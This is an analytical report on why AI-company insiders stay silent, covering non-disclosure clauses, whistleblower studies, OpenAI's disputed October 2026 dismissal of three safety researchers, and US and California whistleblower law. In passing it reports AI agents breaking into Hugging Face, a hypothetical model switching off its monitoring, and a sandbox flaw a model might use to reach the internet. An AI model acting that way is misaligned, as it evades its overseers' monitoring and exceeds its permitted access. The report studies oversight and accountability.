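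For example, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord, in an article Lau and colleagues summarise, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about poor supervision of model tests so that releases would not be delayed. This claim was much more useful than anything in Coxon's thread, because it concerned decisions managers had already made, and records or other witnesses could confirm or refute it. Lawmakers could have asked OpenAI for its testing schedule instead of spending three weeks arguing about what AI researchers believe.

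## How much contracts silence people, compared with money, career and loyalty

An insider may stay silent because she fears breaking her contract or losing her shares, her next job or her friends, or because she has nothing to report. Her silence looks the same from outside whatever the reason, so researchers mostly have to rely on indirect evidence. If contracts are the main reason insiders stay silent, a company or a legislature could solve much of the problem by rewriting a few clauses, but this will help less if people mainly fear for their careers and friendships.

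### A clause that Google may never enforce

To get the job, many staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory had to promise not to disparage the company, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the ban as lasting for life. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). One of them thought that even "if it's not enforceable", the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

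By November 2026 Google said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees, and it had changed the contracts of new hires. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits the change for former staff partly to Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had challenged Google over its cloud contract with Israel. People with the older contracts want those changed too, which is sensible because a company that chooses not to apply a clause can change its mind. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, similarly argues that confidentiality agreements do harm even when employers don't enforce them.

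The staff made this complaint to a national newspaper, which weakens it a little. But they made it anonymously, and readers can't question an anonymous employee or check what she was in a position to know. The clause may therefore lead employees to withhold their names more often than their information.

A collection of cases from AIWI fits this idea. It covers six people who spoke under their own names over many years, and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026 alone. AIWI picked these 22 from more than 70 cases, so they are not a complete count. One of the anonymous disclosures was about OpenAI's search for leakers. Its security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, email and documents, then used it to work out who could have seen the information in a news story. An employee who has heard about that has a reason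 to keep quiet even if her contract doesn't ban criticism.

### When states weaken the contracts

The best evidence on contracts comes from outside AI. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped firms from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, to study what workers wrote after the change. It tests whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs were more common, as they should have if the contracts had been keeping people quiet.

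The effect was larger there, with the average rating falling by about 6%, or about a fifth of a star for a firm with 3.5 stars. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Workers wrote about 8% more about a firm's bad points and the same amount about its good points. These figures come from *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Ratings fell mostly at firms that already had poor ones, which suggests that workers were revealing real problems and had not just become more willing to complain. Workers also hid less about their identities.

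A review takes a few minutes and carries little risk, so it's a weak proxy for a warning about AI. But in their 2022 working paper, Sockin and colleagues also found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies, which take more effort and can start an investigation.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that firms covered by such laws also got more press than other firms, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and that the articles were more negative. The effect was concentrated among firms with many employees and a high media profile, which the largest AI companies also have. Holstead and colleagues infer that employees were sharing more bad news. That is the most likely explanation, though reporters may also have asked more questions once they knew that workers could answer.

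These studies share a weakness, which is that they measure the effects of two legal changes together. Sockin and colleagues note that the same three states also strengthened workers' protection against retaliation. Some workers may have spoken because their contracts no longer bound them to silence, and others because punishing them had become riskier for their employers.

Ljungqvist (2026), in *Discussion of "Non-Disclosure Agreements and the Market for Talent"*, lists this bundling and spillovers between firms among his suggestions for a related paper. After California changes its law, a national employer might rewrite its contracts in every state. Workers in the comparison states would then become freer too, and a study would underestimate the law's effect.

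*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the early draft that Ljungqvist was discussing, found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If employers behave better once their staff can talk, staff have less to complain about, and simply counting complaints will understate how effective the laws were.

Contracts seem to keep some people quiet, and a change in the law can lead them to speak. The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI. These laws freed workers to describe unlawful conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. AI staff also have far more money at stake than most people who review their employer on Glassdoor.

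### What famous whistleblowers had to overcome

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of RAND, compares contracts with other pressures more directly. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri spent about an hour and a half to three hours on each, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields, including what pushed the person to speak and what held them back.

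| What might have held the whistleblower back | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing social standing | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Retaliation | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| Legal consequences | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Harm to the organisation | 7% | 83% | 10% |

Fear of legal consequences was present in 17% of cases, well below concerns about social standing and retaliation, which counts against the idea that contracts are the main obstacle. Even that 17% may have little to do with employment contracts, since a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where a leaker can go to prison. But so many cases were marked "unclear" that legal fears could have been present in as many as 60%.

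The fear of retaliation was realistic. Employers punished 57% to 67% of these whistleblowers (the range again reflects cases where the facts were unclear) and unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%. Speaking out damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

Of the 30 people, at least 87% had a moral motive and 27% had a financial one. The 27% figure is weak evidence of how people respond to money, because only four of the 30 used an official procedure that could have paid them.

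These cases can't show how many people stayed silent, because everyone in the sample spoke. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that every report in it succeeded. The table would look the same whether those 30 people came from 40 who saw something wrong or from 4,000. If broad NDAs, for example, had silenced every employee who signed one, the sample would contain nobody with a broad NDA, and a reader might conclude that such agreements don't matter.

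Loyalty is probably undercounted too. Only two of the 30 hesitated because of the harm they might do to their organisation, but the most loyal employees presumably never became whistleblowers. Beri and Baker tried to make up for this by recording what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found too little to publish.

The sample is also skewed toward well-known cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in it sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker think is partly because a story with a named hero is more likely to become well known. Retaliation may make a case better known too, in which case the retaliation rate of 57% to 67% would be too high for whistleblowers in general.

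### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, avoided part of this problem by starting from the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower. They read roughly 800 news articles about each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who had first exposed each one.

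Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The true share could be higher, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an investor who then got the credit. But somebody inside the company must have known about each fraud, so in most cases the employees who knew did not expose it. The figures also leave out frauds that nobody exposed.

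Money made a clear difference to how often employees exposed fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the law can give a whistleblower a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other features of the industries. The successful whistleblowers in the sample who claimed such rewards collected $46.7 million on average.

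Most employees could not expect such a reward. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they would not do it again.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the federal whistleblower protection passed in 2002 had any effect. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that banning retaliation will lead insiders to speak. But the sample ended only two years after the law passed, and employees may have needed longer to learn about the protection and decide whether to trust it.

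The study did not examine NDAs, so it can't show whether contracts or career concerns silence people more. It does show that people who know about wrongdoing respond to what they stand to gain or lose. A safety researcher at an AI company often has a great deal to lose by speaking, with no $46.7 million reward on offer to offset the loss.

### What AI staff say about their own silence

Surveys of AI staff should be more useful than evidence from hospitals and Glassdoor, but the results so far are limited. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

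The 82% is not a reliable estimate for frontier AI companies, because "AI workers" is a much wider group than their staff. The percentage also means little without the number of people invited and the number who answered, since people who have kept quiet about a danger may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire on the subject. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a worker who didn't object to an exaggerated sales demonstration would count.

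The setting is more informative than the number, because these workers stayed quiet in meetings with their own colleagues. Neither confidentiality agreements nor bans on public criticism stop people from raising concerns there. Something other than a promise of secrecy kept them quiet, and cancelling every NDA would not remove it.

Older surveys are about employees' worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Gantt, a Harvard law student, mentions an anonymous survey from the same year in which many staff at DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were worried about how their employers were developing AI. A person can be worried and still speak freely, so neither result shows how many people held something back.

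AIWI is running a survey with Coventry University that comes closer to the question. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only someone at such a company could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should make them more candid but will make it hard to calculate a response rate for each company.

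### Illustration: $1.7 million at risk

A hypothetical former researcher has $1.7 million in vested equity and $300,000 in other savings. She wants to criticise her old company but thinks it might cancel her equity if she does. The equity figure is the lower press estimate of what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, and the other numbers in this example are invented.

Her average loss is the probability of cancellation multiplied by $1.7 million. But most people would pay more than that to avoid a gamble with nearly everything they own. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts her equally, whether she falls from $2 million to $1 million or from $1 million to $500,000. If p is the probability of cancellation, she would then accept a certain loss of 2 − 2 × 0.15^p million dollars to escape the risk. (The 0.15 is the share of her wealth that she would have left.)

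| Chance of cancellation | Average loss | Certain loss she would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $170,000 | $346,000 |
| 25% | $425,000 | $755,000 |
| 50% | $850,000 | $1,225,000 |

On these assumptions, even a 1% risk costs her as much as a new car.

If the company drops the clause and she believes it has, the risk in the table, which was the largest threat to her, disappears. She may still worry about tender offers, a lawsuit if she reveals something confidential, and whether another AI company will hire her.

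Her friend who still works at the company gains less from removing the clause. Say the friend has the same vested equity plus $1 million that hasn't vested yet. She thinks that criticising the company would carry a 10% chance of losing the vested equity and a 20% chance of being dismissed and losing the unvested equity. Her average loss is $370,000 with the clause and $200,000 without it, before counting any lost salary, so removing the clause cuts the loss by a bit less than half. Transformer made much the same point about OpenAI, where most staff can be dismissed at any time and could lose lucrative future payouts.

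Some consequences of reporting can't be quantified. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* expected that making an official report would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A colleague who stops inviting you to meetings hasn't broken a contract, and it would be hard to prove in court that he did it to punish you.

### Illustration: 100 people who might speak

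The second example is also invented. Suppose 100 insiders know about the same danger, and each has a 1% chance of telling the public, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 63%. Then suppose fear makes each of them five times less likely to speak.

| Each person's chance of speaking | At least one speaks | At least two speak | At least three speak |
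|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

A first warning becomes about three and a half times less likely, but three warnings become about 70 times less likely. A large group may still include one person bold enough to speak, but corroboration requires several, and each added discouragement makes every one of them less likely to do so.

This may explain how insiders can speak out fairly often while the public still lacks evidence it can rely on. A company can dismiss one witness as mistaken or bitter much more easily than it can dismiss three people who describe the same meeting. The main effect of contracts and career concerns is to leave each warning uncorroborated, as Jacob Coxon's remarks about what executives say in private were until colleagues backed him up. Somebody who looks only at whether warnings appear could miss this effect and conclude that contracts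 and careers hardly matter.

The result depends on the size of the group, though. If only four people watched Lena's trials and each has a 1% chance of speaking, the probability that at least one speaks is 3.9%. If each has a 0.2% chance, it is 0.8%, which makes a first warning almost five times less likely. So a specific finding that few people have seen can easily stay hidden, even though big, widely shared worries will usually get out.

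The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. Friends talk to each other, and an alarming event can make a whole team speak up at once. Suppose nobody speaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a crisis gives each of the 100 people a 10% chance of speaking. Their average chance is still 1% a year. The probability of at least one warning in a given year falls from 63% to 10%, but the probability of at least three is also about 10%, because at least three people will almost certainly speak in a crisis year.

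If fear again makes everyone five times less likely to speak, the chance of at least one warning falls to about 9% and the chance of three falls to about 3%. Fear still reduces the chance of corroboration more than the chance of any warning at all, but the difference is much smaller.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. More than 1,100 AI employees signed the July 2026 petition for slower development, which they would hardly have done one at a time. But a petition mostly expresses an opinion, and organising colleagues to reveal a confidential test result is riskier. Fear can also spread through a group. If a company dismisses one outspoken researcher, everyone who hears about it may go quiet in the same week.

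### What data would settle it

A change to Google DeepMind's contracts makes it possible to test how much a non-disparagement clause silences people. Employees who joined shortly before the change have a clause that those who joined shortly afterwards lack or have in a weaker form, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. An independent researcher could survey both groups anonymously, asking whether they had wanted to criticise the company in public and what had stopped them. If their answers were similar, the clause would probably not be what keeps people quiet. The main difficulty is that recent hires may not have seen much worth criticising yet.

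OpenAI could help researchers by publishing how many departing employees signed its old exit papers, how many refused, and how many are still under mutual agreements. AIWI repeats a claim from the LessWrong forum that the terms had bound more than 500 people. With OpenAI's figures, researchers could compare how many signers criticised the company before and after it released them from the terms in May 2024. They would have to allow for other events that month, including the departure of two safety leaders.

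A company-wide survey would be easy to run, provided the company let outsiders design it and published how many people it had invited. The questions would need to separate the effect of contracts from the effects of equity, dismissal, future jobs and friendship. They would also need to distinguish general fears about AI from specific findings, because an employee may feel free to discuss the former but not the latter.

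Studies of whistleblowers lack the most valuable number, which is how many people knew and kept quiet. Investigators could collect it after an incident becomes public, when there is less left to hide. For example, an investigator with the power to protect witnesses could ask everyone at OpenAI who knew about the Hugging Face attack before the public did whether they had thought of telling anyone outside the company, and why they kept quiet.

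## Dismissals in dispute: enforcing confidentiality or punishing dissent

Whether a company dismisses a researcher for leaking or for dissent, it may well say that she broke the rules on sensitive information. OpenAI gave that explanation in October 2026 when it dismissed three safety employees, who deny breaking any rules. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can catch someone breaking a rule and still punish her more harshly because of her views.

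### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and let outsiders examine them.

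The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, at first without naming the three researchers. It reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's statement was vaguer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information and had acted "outside established company procedures".

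Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Journal's later reporting on the investigation. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design improves its performance but makes its reasoning steps harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, reportedly with disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

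Disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time. Someone passing on secrets would have a reason to use them, but so would anyone who values privacy. They also make the case harder to decide, because no one can read the deleted messages to check whether the sender leaked secrets.

Free Press Journal presents the dismissals as following the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) dates the arrest to 9 October, after the dismissals, so it can't have prompted them.

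On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, which had published the article, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify cutting METR's access.

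OpenAI replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not describe a specific violation.

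OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made. It gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

### What each side says about METR and sensitive details

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He added that nobody gave him an example or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he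 denies.

OpenAI's public statements don't quite match these accounts. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR, but told her it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that this work was only part of the complaint. METR could presumably confirm some of what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

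In the letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". If he did, that is a good answer to a charge of carelessness or bad faith, but a weaker one to a charge that he acted outside procedure. A researcher can delete every secret she recognises and still break a rule that someone else must approve the document. She might also miss a detail that seems meaningless to her and from which a rival could learn how the model works. However, if OpenAI knew that its staff shared redacted documents without approval and had never objected, it would be punishing Balesni for an accepted practice.

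Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, even though she asked it to when she no longer needed it. This is probably the easiest of the disputed claims to check, because the IT department should still have her request, and the email system's logs should record any use of her access after the recruiting work ended.

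Several facts that matter to all three cases remain unpublished:

- what information OpenAI believes each person mishandled, and who received it
- the wording of the policies, and whether they required approval before staff shared redacted material
- what OpenAI had authorised Korbak to tell METR, and what it had authorised Greenblatt to see
- what the messages to Greenblatt contained, if anyone still has them
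- the investigators' findings and the evidence behind them

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its file, such as protecting the privacy of other employees and the secrets it says the three mishandled. But Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could do without telling anyone else. He expected it not to write, because he considered the stated reason a pretext.

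METR published a report on 22 October describing gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, so the dismissals did not stop METR's criticism from reaching the public. The report's publication doesn't show how much access METR will get in future.

A week later, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. No court or arbitrator has publicly ruled on the dismissals.

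### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Most of the detail comes from him, as thezvi cautioned at the time. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

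He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign states, and the company's human resources department had given him a formal warning for it. By his account, OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it was dismissing him over the leak rather than warning him. That July, a company spokeswoman told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated his concerns, but that they "did not lead to his separation".

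Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive material from their documents before sharing them. Two such disputes in two and a half years suggest that OpenAI and some of its safety researchers disagree about what counts as sensitive, or about who gets to decide. To avoid a third, OpenAI could name someone to decide within a day or two whether such documents can be shared, and to keep a record of each decision.

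In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual conversations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that she lost her job within weeks of objecting to it and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and attributed it to sexual discrimination by her against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that "almost no one" could prove retaliation in such a case. They are campaigning for stronger legal protection and describe the case in only a few sentences.

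The executive's case does not involve a rule about handling information. A tribunal would have to decide whether the discrimination happened, or at least whether OpenAI honestly believed it had. The timing would matter a great deal, because if the allegation arose before she opposed the product, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI invented it in response. OpenAI also had to take the male employee's complaint seriously if he made it in good faith, whatever she had said about child safety.

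### How a tribunal would decide

American retaliation laws differ, but most require an employee to show that she did something the law protects, that her employer knew about it, and that it contributed to or caused her punishment.

The hardest part of a retaliation claim is often showing that the law protects what the employee did, because many laws cover only reports of lawbreaking made to a government agency or a manager. If the law doesn't protect what the employee did, an American employer can usually dismiss them for it. A dismissal can therefore be legal even if it is retaliation in the ordinary sense of punishment for raising a concern.

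The employer's knowledge matters because an employer can't punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about. That knowledge is easy to prove if she complained to her own manager, but it can be very hard to prove if she reported anonymously. Anonymity may therefore weaken her case if she is dismissed, even though it protected her before then.

Courts treat the timing of a punishment as evidence of its cause. Under California's general whistleblower law, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act, courts presume retaliation until the employer produces evidence against it. By contrast, in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection at all. It also held that an employer does not show a retaliatory motive merely by carrying on with a plan made before the complaint.

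A tribunal also looks at how the employer treated comparable staff. If ten people broke the same rule and only the critic lost her job, the rule probably wasn't the whole reason. But the breaches have to be similar. Forwarding a routine email to a private address is very different from forwarding a model's design, even if one policy forbids both.

The burden of proof can decide a close case. Suppose Lena, the invented safety tester, makes a legally protected report to her manager that the model switched off its monitoring. Six weeks later the company dismisses her for emailing a work file to herself. The judge thinks the report played some part in the decision, but sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the file anyway.

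| Rule | What someone must prove | Result for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination law's rule on retaliation | Lena must show that she would probably have kept her job if she hadn't made the report | She loses, because the chance is only 40% |
| California's general whistleblower law | Lena must show that the report contributed. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway | She wins, because 60% is not clear and convincing |

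The California Supreme Court confirmed the second rule in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The rule suits these disputes because a former employee may have only her memory of a brief meeting, while the employer has most of the relevant evidence, including the investigation file, managers' messages and records of earlier cases.

### The tests applied to the October case

| Test | Helps the researchers | Helps OpenAI | What would settle it |
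|---|---|---|---|
| Protected act | They pressed for outside scrutiny and for models that people can monitor | METR and Redwood are private groups, and many laws don't protect reports to them | What each person reported inside the company, and whether it concerned a breach of law |
| Knowledge | OpenAI had made Korbak its contact with METR | Nothing public | Who made the decision, and what they knew |
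| Timing | OpenAI dismissed them about five weeks after METR's report on Hugging Face | The article about Astra appeared a month before the dismissals | When each person became a suspect, and why |
| Comparable staff | Nothing public | Nothing public | How OpenAI handled similar breaches by people who weren't critics |
| Stated reason | Korbak says that nobody put it in writing | OpenAI mentioned "accessing" information a week before Wang described the email allegation | The investigation file |

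The last row matters because employers who invent a reason sometimes change it once the employee replies. OpenAI's statements have been vague but fairly consistent, and the first already contained a word that fits the accusation against Wang. So OpenAI probably didn't invent that accusation in response to the letter. This doesn't show that the accusation was true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

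An outsider can infer very little from the timing of the dismissals, because the suspected leak and the researchers' campaign concerned the same subject. The researchers had argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning visible, and the article was about a model that shows less of it. An honest investigator would naturally have suspected them, but an irritated executive would also have had a motive to dismiss them.

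Political pressure on OpenAI doesn't settle the question either. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent Altman a letter about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Three days later Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. A company under that scrutiny might want fewer employees talking to evaluators, but it would also know that dismissing METR's main technical contact would look bad.

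It also doesn't prove much that all three cared strongly about safety. Suppose that 50 employees deal with outside safety groups and 45 of them are outspoken about safety (both numbers are invented). Three people picked at random from that group would all be outspoken about 72% of the time. If they were picked from a whole company in which one person in ten was outspoken, the figure would be about 0.1%. The smaller group is the closer comparison, since OpenAI was looking for a leak that might have reached a safety researcher.

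A better comparison would look at critics and non-critics who did similar things. Some OpenAI employees have presumably used disappearing messages with friends at other companies, or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. If OpenAI had only reminded those people of the rules, its treatment of the three would look much worse. OpenAI could give a tribunal or a congressional committee figures on how it handled such cases without naming anyone.

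On the public facts, a lawsuit would probably have most trouble showing that the three researchers did something the law protects, at least as far as it relied on conversations with METR and Redwood. That difficulty is weak evidence of whether OpenAI treated them fairly. An outsider should be unsure about that, and OpenAI could do much more than the researchers to reduce the doubt, because it has the records of the dismissals.

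### Whether colleagues have gone quiet

The three wrote that what people were hearing about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was to expect the same if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She also wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

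This is plausible, and the three know the people concerned, but their evidence is second-hand and they have a stake in the dispute. Forlini describes a debate inside OpenAI about why the company had dismissed the three, which suggests that staff weren't silent in the first week. But staff who are willing to argue with each other may still be afraid to call METR.

Some deterrence is legitimate. If one of the three did pass on a model's design, OpenAI would want to deter others from doing the same. But a dismissal can deter too much when employees can't tell what the offence was. An employee who knows that a colleague was dismissed for sending an unapproved document can get her own documents approved. If she knows only that he talked to METR in the wrong way, she may avoid METR even when OpenAI wants her to talk to it. Unenforceable NDAs similarly deter employees who don't know that they are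 unenforceable, according to a March 2026 US government report that Sayidali and colleagues cite.

OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three. It could publish its rules for contact with outside assessors, with examples of what staff may send and what needs approval, and state that following those rules will never count as misconduct.

To judge whether the dismissals frightened people, it would help to compare safety reports from two groups of staff before and after October. The total number of reports might fall because OpenAI had fixed some problems, or rise because the autumn's incidents had produced new ones. Suppose that employees who work with outside assessors raised 20 concerns in the three months before the dismissals and 8 in the three months after, while similar employees without such contacts went from 20 to 16. If the first group had followed the same trend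 as the second, it would also have raised 16, so a rough estimate of the effect would be 8 fewer concerns. With numbers this small, chance could explain part of the difference.

METR and similar groups could also record how many employees they ask to interview, how many agree, and how many insist on having a company lawyer in the room, and then compare OpenAI with companies that have dismissed nobody. AIWI's survey of AI staff might help too if it records the date of each answer and has enough OpenAI responses from before October.

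Any such measure could miss the most cautious people. Someone frightened enough to stop using Signal may not trust an anonymous survey either, especially after hearing that the company asked colleagues to unlock their personal phones.

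## Which warnings the law protects, and what the pending bills would add

An American employee who warns the authorities about a danger usually has legal protection only if somebody has also broken a law. This leaves a large gap in protection for warnings about AI, because few laws govern how companies build and test their models. California, New York and the European Union have each closed part of this gap. Several proposals in Congress would close more of it, but none had become law by early December 2026.

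Marta, a hypothetical engineer, works for a large private AI company in San Francisco. She builds the sealed environments where her colleagues test unreleased models, and she finds a flaw that a model might use to reach the internet. Her managers log the problem and continue testing. Before anything goes wrong, she reports the flaw to a federal agency, and the company fires her for it.

### Federal laws written for fraud

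Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Section 806 forbids listed companies to punish employees for telling a federal agency, Congress or a manager about what they reasonably believe to be securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. This doesn't help Marta, because her company is private and a weak test environment is not fraud. The act will cover staff at OpenAI and Anthropic once those companies list their shares, but it will still protect only reports of fraud or SEC violations. Marta's warning might count as a report of fraud if her company had assured investors that its test environments were secure when it knew they weren't.

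The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies, including double back pay. But it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

The SEC also wrote Rule 21F-17 under Dodd-Frank, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers relied on it. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore act against a contract without showing that it kept anyone quiet. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

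The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's agreements are alleged to have done the same. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a contract that stopped Marta from describing the flaw she found to another agency wouldn't violate it.

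A few federal laws protect warnings about a danger even if it breaks no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites the protections for railway workers who report hazardous conditions and for federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. No federal law protects such warnings from private-sector AI employees.

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies to almost every employer in the state. It protects an employee who tells a government agency, or a manager with authority over her, about something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. She is protected even if she is wrong about the law, but not if she reports a danger she has no reason to think is illegal. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold considered this law the most important protection available to staff at frontier companies.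 They thought the main reason for a new federal bill was that the California law covers only reports of lawbreaking.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, adds protection for some warnings about danger. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies have done. The law protects an employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

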